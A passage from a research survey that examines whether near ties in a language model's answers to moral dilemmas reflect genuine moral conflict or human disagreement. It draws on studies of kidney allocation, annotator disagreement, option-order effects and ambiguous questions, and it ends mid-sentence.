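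Even without added noise, matching an average is weak evidence of how a model treats individual cases. A model might save the larger group 75% of the time because it gives that option a probability of 75% in every scenario. Another might give it 100% when the choice is three lives against two and 50% when it is five against one. If half the scenarios are of each kind, both models average 75%, but the second is tied on the scenarios where the choice should be clearer.

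The experiment could not detect this, because it measured preferences and uncertainty on separate sets of scenarios. The distances came from written choices in 10,000 randomly generated scenarios, and the entropies came from token probabilities in the other 9,000.

A small check with human annotators is also inconclusive. Three people answered 100 questions, and the mean squared error between their average choices and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout. If the two options count as 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. So even the model with the largest gain in the main experiment did no better than a constant answer of 0.5. Kwon and colleagues say that models should ideally learn uncertainty from their training data instead of having it injected when they answer.

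### Whether the choices fit a ranking of values

Reading a near tie as two moral considerations of almost equal weight makes sense only if the model chooses as though the considerations have weights. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a minimal requirement for this, transitivity. If a model judges one act worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, it should judge the first worse than the third. If it doesn't, no ranking can reproduce its choices.

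The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. Each prompt described two wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one set, a boy sets traps for stray cats, a woman sprays graffiti on a courthouse and an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

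Seven principles make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two presentation orders, each model produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities, for a total of 60 sets across all models. The researchers compared each set with three standards.

| Standard | What the probabilities must allow | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, weakly | The higher-ranked wrong gets at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
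| One ranking, decisively | The higher-ranked wrong gets at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Each choice could come from a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mix | 13 of 60 |

Sixty percent of the sets met the weak standard, far more than chance would produce. Coin flips would meet it only about once in 400 attempts, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to choose winners in 21 pairs fit a ranking. A model that rates two wrongs equally bad should fail the decisive standard, so failing it is not necessarily a fault. GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight sets that met the decisive standard.

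Presentation order is a more serious problem. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two situations in each pair changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. Some changes were minor, such as two neighbouring principles swapping places, but others were drastic. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

A preference for one position could even create a false ranking. Suppose the situations in each pair always follow the same order of principles, with fairness before loyalty, loyalty before sanctity, and so on. A model that always chose the first situation would produce a perfectly decisive ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. Grok came close to this for the most severe wrongs, where its second ranking was almost the exact reverse of its first. A transitive ranking is therefore evidence of moral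 weights only if it holds when the order is reversed.

What a near tie can mean depends on which standard the choices meet:

- **If they fit one ranking,** a near tie may show that the model treats two wrongs as similarly bad. This is the easiest case to interpret, provided the ranking also survives a change of order.
- **If they fit a mixture,** a 50/50 split means that half the mix ranks each wrong as worse. This resembles a person whose credence is divided between moral views, although the mixture could equally reflect different people's opinions in the training text.
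- **If they fit neither,** a near tie can't be read as closeness on any scale of wrongness. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the cat traps are worse than the graffiti, and 90% that the graffiti is worse than the joke. On a scale where logit differences add up, the traps should beat the joke 99% of the time. If the model instead gives the traps 45%, a check for near ties will flag the pair that should have been easiest.

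Conversely, a model's choices can form a cycle without any near ties, if it firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a cycle among the same three wrongs in both presentation orders, so order alone doesn't explain the cycles.

Averaging can hide these problems. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weak standard and the mixture standard. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. This is partly mathematical, because averaging can make choices fit a mixture of rankings when the individual sets don't, but it can't do the reverse. Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact and say it matches none of the individual sets, but in their detailed results GPT-5.2 gave its averaged ranking in both orders at the fourth severity level.

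Averaging over the two orders also removes position bias, so some of the shared ranking may be real. But human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level, so the models may have been ranking the severity of the examples rather than the principles behind them.

Another way to look for competing moral views is inside the model. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activity. One predicted verdicts in scenarios about duties, and the other in scenarios about consequences. With p₁ and p₂ as the two probes' probabilities and c₁ and c₂ as their confidence, the conflict score is

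conflict = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict score of 0.64, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.04, so the score is high only when both probes are confident and disagree.

They then compared scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, with ten sampled answers per prompt. Choice entropy rose with conflict in all three models tested, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation. Even without adjusting for this, conflict scores account for only about 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy.

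This would be the most direct evidence that near ties come from conflicting moral considerations, but later checks by Xu and colleagues weakened it. The probes' predictions often changed when the same scenario was reworded. Pushing the model's internal activity in the directions the probes had found changed its preference for option A or B, but didn't make its moral answers more accurate. Harder or more confusing scenarios could also increase both conflict and entropy, even when duties and consequences don't clash.

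## Whether competition matches human disagreement and indecision

Scherrer and colleagues judged for themselves which scenarios were ambiguous, and Kwon and colleagues compared models with human averages. McElfresh and colleagues' kidney questions allow a closer comparison, because we know how many people chose each patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put 14 of these choices to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

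### Sixty answers to each question

Nine of the pairs differ in only one of age, drinking and number of dependent children, and five differ in more than one. Each model answered the set of 14 questions 60 times at a temperature of 1, with its earlier answers still visible in the conversation. The study therefore measures answer competition by sampling rather than from logits.

On average, 17.31% of people went against the majority. The models' figures ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but "the majority" for each model seems to be the model's own usual choice, not the choice most people made. Claude gave its less common answer 35% of the time on one question, 20%, 18% and 8% on three others, and 2% on three more. The average over all 14 questions is 6.2%. The same calculation reproduces the published figure for every other model except GPT-4o, for which it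 gives 0.1% instead of 2.98%. So the low percentages show that each model usually repeated its own answer, and they would be just as low for a model that always disagreed with most people.

Near ties were very rare. The less common answer reached 40% in only two of the 126 combinations of model and question, so a rule that sent near ties to a person would have sent almost none of these cases.

The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed over dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents, while most people chose the one with more.

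Some of the results for individual questions look unreliable. On the same two questions, six models switched from one patient to the other when the temperature rose from 0 to 1, then switched back at 2. Temperature alone shouldn't cause this, since it never changes which option has the higher logit. The patients' descriptions may have been in a different order in some runs. A change in order would affect any claim about which patient a model preferred, but not the finding that its answers hardly varied.

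### Firm answers where people divide

Another experiment suggests why there were so few near ties. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Dickerson and colleagues compared the choices of 289 people with 30 runs of each model. People generally put age before drinking, but made exceptions when a young patient drank heavily and was in remission from cancer. Two DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts, and Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the lighter drinker.

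Suppose a model choosing between two patients compares their ages first and considers other facts only if the ages match. One patient is a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer, and the other is a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks. A person weighing all these facts might feel torn, but the model would choose based on age alone. Its answers would compete only when the patients were alike in everything it considered, and those pairs involve the least moral conflict.

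Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs of patients from an earlier study that were designed to divide people. When one patient was better in every respect, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often preferred the patient most people had not chosen. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time spent on the waiting list. Because the models' preferences were stable, repeating a question would not have revealed that it was controversial.

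### Offering a coin

A model forced to choose might have no way to show hesitation. Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated the 14 questions with the option of flipping a coin. In the original study, people with this option used it for about 30% of their answers. The models rarely used it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less than people.

The researchers then replaced the coin with four other ways to avoid choosing a patient: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

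Conversation history also affected the answers. When each question came in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so for one. In the full experiment, a series of firm answers may have encouraged the models to give more of them. Raising the temperature to 2 made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose the coin almost every time, but it also made them produce a lot of gibberish, so those choices are poor evidence of moral hesitation.

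How often a model declines to decide also depends on the situation and on the alternatives it is given. The models in *Act or Escalate?* handed over the decision in most of their Moral Machine dilemmas. So if models rarely choose a coin flip on kidney questions, that doesn't show that language models are generally reluctant to defer.

### More indecision at the wrong times

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can make models less decisive. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 kidney decisions from each of 132 people. They fine-tuned four open models on the first 30 from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. They ran one version of the experiment with the coin and one without.

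The models became better at predicting what people chose. The accuracy of Qwen 3 14B rose from 58% to 77% without the coin and from 45% to 66% with it. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well (78% and 64%).

Before training, none of the four models chose to flip the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

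A model can have the right rate of indecision and still be useless for deciding which cases need review. Suppose a hospital must choose between two patients in each of 1,000 pairs, and people would be undecided about 300 of the pairs. A model that flips a coin for 300 pairs chosen at random matches the human rate exactly, but people would find only about 90 of those pairs hard. If the hospital reviewed the pairs the model flipped a coin for, reviewers would spend about 70% of their time on the other 210, and about 210 hard pairs would go unreviewed.

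The fine-tuned models may have done only slightly better than flipping the coin at random. If people flipped the coin in 30% of the test cases, as they did in the original study, random flips would be wrong 70% of the time, compared with over 60% for the models.

However, the test is strict, because it compared each model answer with one person's decision and the prompt didn't identify that person. If 30% of people would flip a coin for any given pair, but a different 30% each time, even a model that estimated that share perfectly could not predict which individual would flip. A better test would give each pair to many people and check whether the model's probability of choosing the coin rises with the share of people who choose it.

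### Predicting where annotators will split

Researchers have tested this kind of match on a larger scale with annotators, people who label texts used to train or test AI systems. Most of the tasks involve subjective judgments, such as identifying the emotion in a comment, rather than moral dilemmas.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compare models with annotators in two ways. Let p be the share of annotators who answer yes to an item, and q the share that a model predicts. The variance of the human answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if they split evenly. The two scores are

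variance correlation = correlation across items between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q)

distribution distance = average across items of |p − q|

Suppose that 90%, 70% and 50% of people call three acts acceptable. The table shows how three imaginary models would score.

| Shares the model predicts | Variance correlation | Distribution distance |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 95%, 93% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 70%, 72%, 75% | −0.91 | 0.16 |
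| 10%, 30%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The top-row model is much too confident in every answer, but it ranks the three acts correctly by uncertainty, so sending a reviewer the case it is least confident about would pick out the act that divides people most. The middle-row model is closer to people on average, yet it is least confident about the act on which people agree most. The bottom-row model matches exactly how divided people are but favors the opposite side. Variance correlation therefore matters more than distance when choosing which cases to review.

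Ni and colleagues tested models on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Only hate speech has an obvious moral side. The models estimated the split among annotators either by stating a percentage or by naming the most likely label ten times, with the counts used as the estimate. Stated percentages gave a better variance correlation than the counts in 95% of matched comparisons.

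This counts against answer competition, since repeated sampling is one way to measure it. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because a model that expects 60% of people to say yes should name "yes" as the most likely label every time. But a near-tie rule has the same weakness, because a model's answer may reveal less about the minority view as the model gets better at identifying the majority view.

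The effect of reasoning depended on how the models had been trained. Ni and colleagues compared preference-trained chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, whose training rewarded answers that a program could check. On the items that divided annotators most, the R1 models had the smaller distribution distance in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. But asking the chat models to reason step by step reduced their distance in 70% of comparisons. In most of the 40 examples the researchers read, the R1 models' responses relied on every annotator applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' responses took annotators' different backgrounds into account.

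The case against reward training looks weaker on average distances. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the R1 models did worse on divisive items than chat models that reasoned, but on four of the five datasets they did better than chat models that answered immediately. On a random selection of items, the results were mixed. So reward training seems to remove some of the benefit of reasoning, but it doesn't always leave a model worse than one that doesn't reason.

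### Uncertainty and disagreement, item by item

The models' task in that study was explicitly to predict what other people would say. A near-tie rule instead uses the uncertainty in a model's own answer, as does *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026). That study used 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. The annotators were unanimous on only 4.1%. The researchers compared this disagreement with the uncertainty of classifiers trained for the task and of two language models, whose token probabilities they read directly. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, sampling 40 answers per comment from each of four language models.

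All the tasks in the table are subjective, and none is a moral dilemma. The correlations come from different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What people judged | Source of the model's uncertainty | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | Severity of cyberbullying | Trained classifier | 0.12 |
| Bisharat and colleagues | Severity of cyberbullying | Token probabilities, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.15 |
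| Bisharat and colleagues | Severity of cyberbullying | Token probabilities, GPT-4o-mini | −0.10 |
| Inoshita and colleagues | Emotion in Reddit comments | Repeated answers, four models | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Inoshita and colleagues | Emotion in Reddit comments | Trained classifier | 0.47 |
| Ni and colleagues | Hate speech | Stated percentages, averaged over models | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Ni and colleagues | Helpfulness of chatbot replies | Stated percentages, averaged over models | 0.14 to 0.18 |

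The result for GPT-4o-mini is the least reliable because the interface returned only the 15 most likely tokens. For 97% of comments, at least one of the three severity words was not among them, and the researchers counted any missing word as having zero probability.

Bisharat and colleagues call a comment contested if fewer than four annotators chose the same level of severity. A model made errors 1.9 times as often on contested comments as on clear ones, but the entropy of its probabilities separated the two with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

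This result may understate how well a model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement. Five annotators give only a rough measure of disagreement, which lowers any correlation. The test also used only comments that at least three annotators considered bullying, which excluded plainly harmless ones. The clear moral scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues often included a plainly harmless option, and such cases may be easier for a model to recognise.

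Training a model specifically to detect disagreement can work better. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied people who had labelled the values behind political and religious arguments, such as security or achievement. This task is closer to ethics, though the annotators were identifying values, not judging what was right. Models that predicted each annotator's labels, which the researchers then compared, scored at most 0.36 on F1 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1). Random guessing scored 0.51. A version of Llama trained to predict disagreement directly scored 0.80. Some of the gap may come from the training data, which the researchers balanced with paraphrased examples only for the direct method.

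Even when human and model uncertainty rise together, moral conflict may not be the cause. Inoshita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Falk and Lapesa in which people and models labelled the moral themes in texts. Complex writing made both less certain. A confusingly worded account of the mother's request could have the same effect.

### One model and a population

One objection to the kidney comparison is that asking one model 60 times is very different from asking 60 people. The 17.31% measures how much people differ from one another. Someone who firmly believes that younger patients should come first would also give the same answer 60 times, and we wouldn't call that a fault. The objection also applies to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which asks a model about each moral dilemma once for every human judgement and compares the shares of "acceptable" answers. It would be fairer to compare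 a model's repeated answers with repeated answers from the same person. The controversial kidney pairs came from a study that questioned people over several sessions, so such data may already exist.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are concerned with how a system behaves when an organisation uses it repeatedly, and aren't treating a model as a population. They think the system's spread of answers should match the public's in that setting. They also tested whether models could imitate individuals. They gave each model 20 of a person's kidney decisions and had it predict the next 20. With these examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%, while a decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 77%. This is good evidence against using a model's random variation as a substitute for differences between people, but it doesn't show that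 a single decision-maker ought to vary as a population does.

The reply is right that repeated use matters, since a model's unusual view could affect every patient in a country, not just one doctor's patients. But matching the public's spread of answers would be a strange remedy. If 83% of people would give the kidney to the younger patient, a matched system would randomly give it to the older one in 17% of identical cases, and the patients who lost out would have good reason to complain. *Who Gets the Kidney?* makes more sensible recommendations, including showing the user several plausible choices with their frequencies and recording cases where the model abstains so that someone can review them.

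A near-tie rule can work even if a model doesn't mirror the public, as long as competition is higher on questions that divide people than on questions that don't, as with the overconfident model in the top row of the earlier table. Dickerson and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their samples are too uniform to provide it. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer all 60 times on 13 of the 14 questions. Its logits might still differ between those questions, for example by giving the leading answer a probability of 98% on one and 99.99% on another. Researchers could check this because Llama's weights are public.

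### Whether disagreement is the right target

People can disagree because some of them have made a mistake. Skorski and Landowska (2025) adopt a version of this view in *Beyond Human Judgment*. They didn't measure models' uncertainty, but they estimated how often annotators and models overlook moral themes in a text. Their statistical method assumes that each text has one true label and that annotators report it with varying reliability. By this measure, people missed a theme 52.7% of the time when it was there, compared with 19.4% for the models. The method guarantees part of this conclusion, because if two people reasonably read a text differently, it must count one of them as wrong.

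*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) suggests that many differences between annotators are stable, which is a reason to take their disagreement more seriously. Annotators agreed less on whether a text appealed to authority, loyalty or purity than on whether it appealed to care or fairness. Modelling each annotator separately improved F1 by about 20% for authority and 19% for purity, but by only 7% for fairness. Knowing who the annotator was should not help this much if the disagreement were mostly random carelessness, though some annotators might still be consistently careless.

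Even real disagreement among annotators may not be the best guide to which cases need review. Bisharat and colleagues simulated sending 30% of the cyberbullying comments to human moderators. The model's accuracy on the rest was 75.0% when they sent the comments annotators had disagreed on most, and 77.0% when they sent those the model was least confident about. Combining the two criteria gave 77.2%, no real improvement over confidence alone.

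But accuracy here means agreement with the most common label. If three annotators call a comment moderate and two call it severe, a model that answers "moderate" gets full credit. This is reasonable for a system meant to reproduce majority decisions, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers considered the minority view, which may be the main reason to involve a person in a moral decision. Ni and colleagues make a related point about calibration. A model can be certain that most people will say yes, and be right, without indicating that 40% will say no.

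The cases people disagree about can also differ from the cases they are undecided about. When McElfresh and colleagues described two kidney patients who were alike except for a small difference in drinking, most people flipped a coin if that was an option, but most chose the lighter drinker if they had to pick a patient. A signal that matched indecision would flag this pair, but one that matched disagreement under forced choice would not. The reverse is possible on assisted dying, where the public could be evenly split even though many people have no doubt about their own view. No single number can match both disagreement and indecision, so the system's designer has to decide which one matters.

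Even if competition between a model's answers matched public disagreement perfectly, the match would not show which considerations the model was weighing. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) asked people and models to label 500 ethical questions and give their reasons. The models often chose the same label as most people but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. Similarly, a model's answers to the mother's request could be tied because the model was unsure about the law, while people were divided over whether ending her suffering could justify killing her.

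If the goal is to find public disagreement, a developer could do so more directly than by looking for near ties. They could ask the model to estimate how people would divide, train a separate model to detect disagreement, or consult a survey. For the mother's request, Gallup's nearly even split on doctor-assisted suicide is a better sign that the question is contested than the 75% or more that four models gave to "refuse".

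## Why competition can appear or vanish for other reasons

Candidate answers can nearly tie for reasons unrelated to moral difficulty, such as the order of the options or an irrelevant story earlier in the prompt. A rule that flags near ties then raises a false alarm. A model can also answer firmly because it misread an unclear question or because its training rewarded firm verdicts, and the rule then misses a case that deserves review.

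### Order, labels and layout

Swapping the order of two options can change a model's moral verdict, although it shouldn't. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave Gemma 4 4B, a small open model, the 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of them.

Suppose the logit difference in favour of refusing is c + b when "refuse" comes first and c − b when it comes second, where c comes from the content and b from the order of the options. Swapping the order changes the verdict whenever |b| > |c|. This is most likely when the content leaves the options nearly balanced, so a flip is some evidence that they are.

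The same study found this pattern when two Gemma models judged which of two arguments was better, using 15,000 pairs that people had already rated. The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, reversed itself on 16.6% of the pairs that people rated nearly equal and 2.6% of those where people's preference was strongest. For the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, the rates were 35.1% and 22.7%. A reversal by the larger model is therefore a fairly good sign that a pair is close, but the smaller model often reverses itself even on easy pairs.

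The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, but the answer depends on whether the researcher averages probabilities or logit differences. If the content favors "refuse" by a logit difference of 1 (c) and order shifts that difference by 3 (b) in either direction, "refuse" gets 98% in one order and 12% in the other. The average probability is 55%, which looks like a near tie. Averaging the logit differences gives 1, or a probability of 73%, which is what the content alone would produce. This correction is exact only if order shifts the logit difference by the same amount in both directions.

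A model may also favour a letter, such as A, whatever it stands for. If A always comes first, swapping the actions gives each action both letters and both positions, so averaging the two orders cancels both biases. Averaging doesn't remove a habit of refusing or other effects of the labels, such as their effect on the benefit of dropout, which Kwon and colleagues found.

A more thorough remedy is to average over question forms as well. Scherrer and colleagues did this, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* did it again for newer models. The result still depends on which forms the researcher includes.

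van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, show how much that choice can matter. They used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, changed 22.5%.

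Without instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change may come from how another model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, since two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, an average over such different layouts might not describe how a model behaves in any of them.

### Several wordings and several good answers

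When a model answers in its own words, different wordings of the same position compete for probability. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition in 2021. Suppose a model assigns 60% of its probability to helping the mother die, split equally among four phrasings, and 40% to "I would refuse". Each of the four phrasings gets only 15%, so the most likely single reply is the refusal.

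Grouping replies by meaning, as semantic entropy does, solves this problem but doesn't help when a question has several good answers. If the mother's child asks what to do for her today, a model might divide its probability among calling the hospice, sitting with her, and asking what she fears most. The entropy of N equally likely answers is log₂ N bits, so an even split among these three would give about 1.58 bits, even if the model had no doubt that each was a good idea.

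Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this weakens uncertainty scores. They wrote 539 sets of factual questions, each with one version that has a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and one too vague to answer. Five models answered the questions, and the researchers scored each uncertainty measure on how well it picked out answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. Verbal confidence fell much further, from 0.611 to 0.262.

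Restricting the model to fixed options such as "assist" and "refuse" avoids both problems. But it brings back the effects of option order and labels, and it may exclude the answer the model would have given without the restriction, such as trying better pain control first.

### Missing knowledge

A near tie can also come from a missing fact. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the answer probabilities alone can't show whether it does. In one of their examples, a model is asked which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks. The only right answer is insulin, so a model that spreads its probability over several hormones is missing that fact. When the question is how to treat type 2 diabetes, a model that spreads its probability over several drugs may be correct, because several are plausible treatments.

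The proof measures a model's error as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's. If a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, its error is 1 bit when only one is right and zero when both are equally good. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to that output can distinguish them.

Using several models doesn't solve the problem. If half of them give one answer a probability of 1 and the other half give the other answer a probability of 1, their average is 50/50, and the error could again be 1 bit or zero.

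Tomov and colleagues tested existing uncertainty measures on factual questions with several right answers. To estimate the true distribution of answers, they counted how often the relevant facts appeared together in text. When the question asked for "one essential component of the fire triangle", the estimate was 36% for fuel, 35% for heat and 29% for oxygen. On these questions, the measures were close to random at identifying where a model's knowledge was poor.

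A developer can still test whether a particular fact matters by supplying it. Suppose a model gives "assist" 50% in the mother's case. Adding to the prompt that better pain control is available lowers this to 10%, while adding instead that doctors have tried everything raises it to 90%. In both cases the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so about half of the original uncertainty depended on that fact. If "assist" had stayed near 50% both times, the uncertainty would have another cause. However, the developer must first guess which fact to supply.

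### Irrelevant stories

Shaw and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text can change a model's choice in a dilemma. They placed a short story before each scenario. The story was about something pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They left out stories that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family, and began each scenario with "Later" to separate it from the story.

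On the clear scenarios, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of following the moral rule was 96.2%, and unpleasant stories lowered it by more than 30 percentage points. The drop relative to a neutral story was not much more than 10 points for any model, so most of Llama's decline seems to come from having a story in the prompt, whatever its mood. GPT-4.1 was more stable, and many of its shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

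The averages again don't show whether competition rose. Llama's average could have fallen to about 66% because its answers were more closely split on every scenario, which would cause false alarms on clear questions. It could also have fallen because Llama firmly chose the wrong action in some scenarios, which a check for near ties would miss.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and made it larger for Gemma and Llama. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect on clear scenarios but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B's reasoning was about how the story might have affected the person's mood, and so what they were likely to do, when the question was what they should do.

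Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting prompts down to the core facts before asking for a decision. In a real case, deciding which facts are core takes judgement. A foul smell in the mother's room might be irrelevant, or it might be a sign of the neglect that makes her want to die.

### Whether varying verdicts are less stable

Some evidence does favour the signal. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each of four models for 15 verdicts on each of 200 Reddit posts. They also altered the posts in 11 ways, such as changing a trivial detail, adding a line of self-defence or retelling the story in the third person, and counted how often the verdict differed from the first of the original 15. They calculated entropy from the other 14, so that one chance result couldn't affect both numbers.

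The entropy scale runs from 0, when every run gives the same verdict, to 1, when the runs spread evenly over all five verdicts. At an entropy of 0.05, an alteration had an estimated 15% to 25% chance of flipping the verdict, depending on the model. At 0.4, the chance was 35% to 55%, about twice as high. The correlation between entropy and flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

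In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. In an altered version, he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the models now blamed him.

Part of the doubling would occur even if the alterations had no effect. A 9 to 5 split among 14 runs gives an entropy of about 0.4. With that split, two verdicts on the same unaltered post would differ 46% of the time, in the middle of the 35% to 55% range. The study therefore gives good evidence that entropy identifies verdicts a model won't repeat, but weaker evidence that those verdicts are more sensitive to changes in the story.

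At low entropy, repeated runs rarely disagree, so most of the flips there must come from the alterations. Even a verdict that is stable across runs can change with the narrator. Retelling a post in a different voice changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits, a rate no higher than the usual variation between repeated runs on the same post.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared models and also found that firmness does little to prevent shifts in judgment. It added morally relevant details to dilemmas, such as making the people at risk the decision-maker's own family. In most cases, the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule, and models that had followed the rules firmly shifted about as much as the rest. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since many people think family ties matter. For a near-tie rule,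 these results mean that a firm answer to the bare dilemma is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a fuller description.

### Sampled verdicts and token readings

The entropy in the Reddit study comes from counting verdicts across complete replies, whereas a token reading uses probabilities from one position in one reply. The two should give similar results when the verdict comes first, apart from sampling error and the effect of temperature.

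Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4, which makes every logit difference 2.5 times as large. An 80 to 20 split, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, becomes 97 to 3. Fourteen samples from that distribution would all be the same about two times in three, giving a measured entropy of zero. Some verdicts that looked completely stable may therefore have involved moderate competition that reading the token probabilities would have detected.

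The advantage shifts to sampling when the explanation comes first, because a token reading then covers only one line of reasoning.

### Firm answers to unclear questions

Models can also make the opposite error and answer confidently when doubt would be appropriate. Goloburda and colleagues removed details from questions until nobody could answer them without asking for more information. The models almost never asked. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it, with lower uncertainty scores than on questions they got wrong. When the researchers mixed these vague questions with clear ones, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.444. The questions were factual, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

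A moral question can be unclear in the same way. "My mother wants it to stop. Should I help her?" might refer to ending treatment or ending her life. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 97% on the first reading and 5% on the second. If both readings contribute equally to its answer, "yes" gets 51%, and the near tie triggers a review. If the model considers only the first reading, "yes" gets 97%, and a child who meant the second may take this as approval to help end her life.

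*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes directly measuring how much the interpretations of a question vary. A language model lists ways to clarify the question, a program groups those with the same meaning, and the entropy over the groups measures the question's ambiguity. On three sets of ambiguous questions, the method had an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that compare answers. Both are weak, but the new method generates far less text.

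Nahum and colleagues prove that answers reveal all the ambiguity in a question if each reading leads with certainty to one answer and no two readings share an answer. A yes-or-no moral question with three readings can't meet this condition, because at least two readings must share an answer. The answers will then understate the ambiguity. They can also overstate it when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same reading.

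A shared answer can be harmless. If the model would refuse the mother's request on every reading, the ambiguity doesn't affect the immediate decision. The ambiguity could still affect what the model writes next, and the agreement might be a coincidence if the model has little information about one of the situations.

### Training for firm verdicts

Scherrer and colleagues suspected that preference training had made some models answer ambiguous scenarios more firmly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show that a different kind of training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that no single action could fulfil. Gemma 4 4B wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs, and training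 rewarded the winners.

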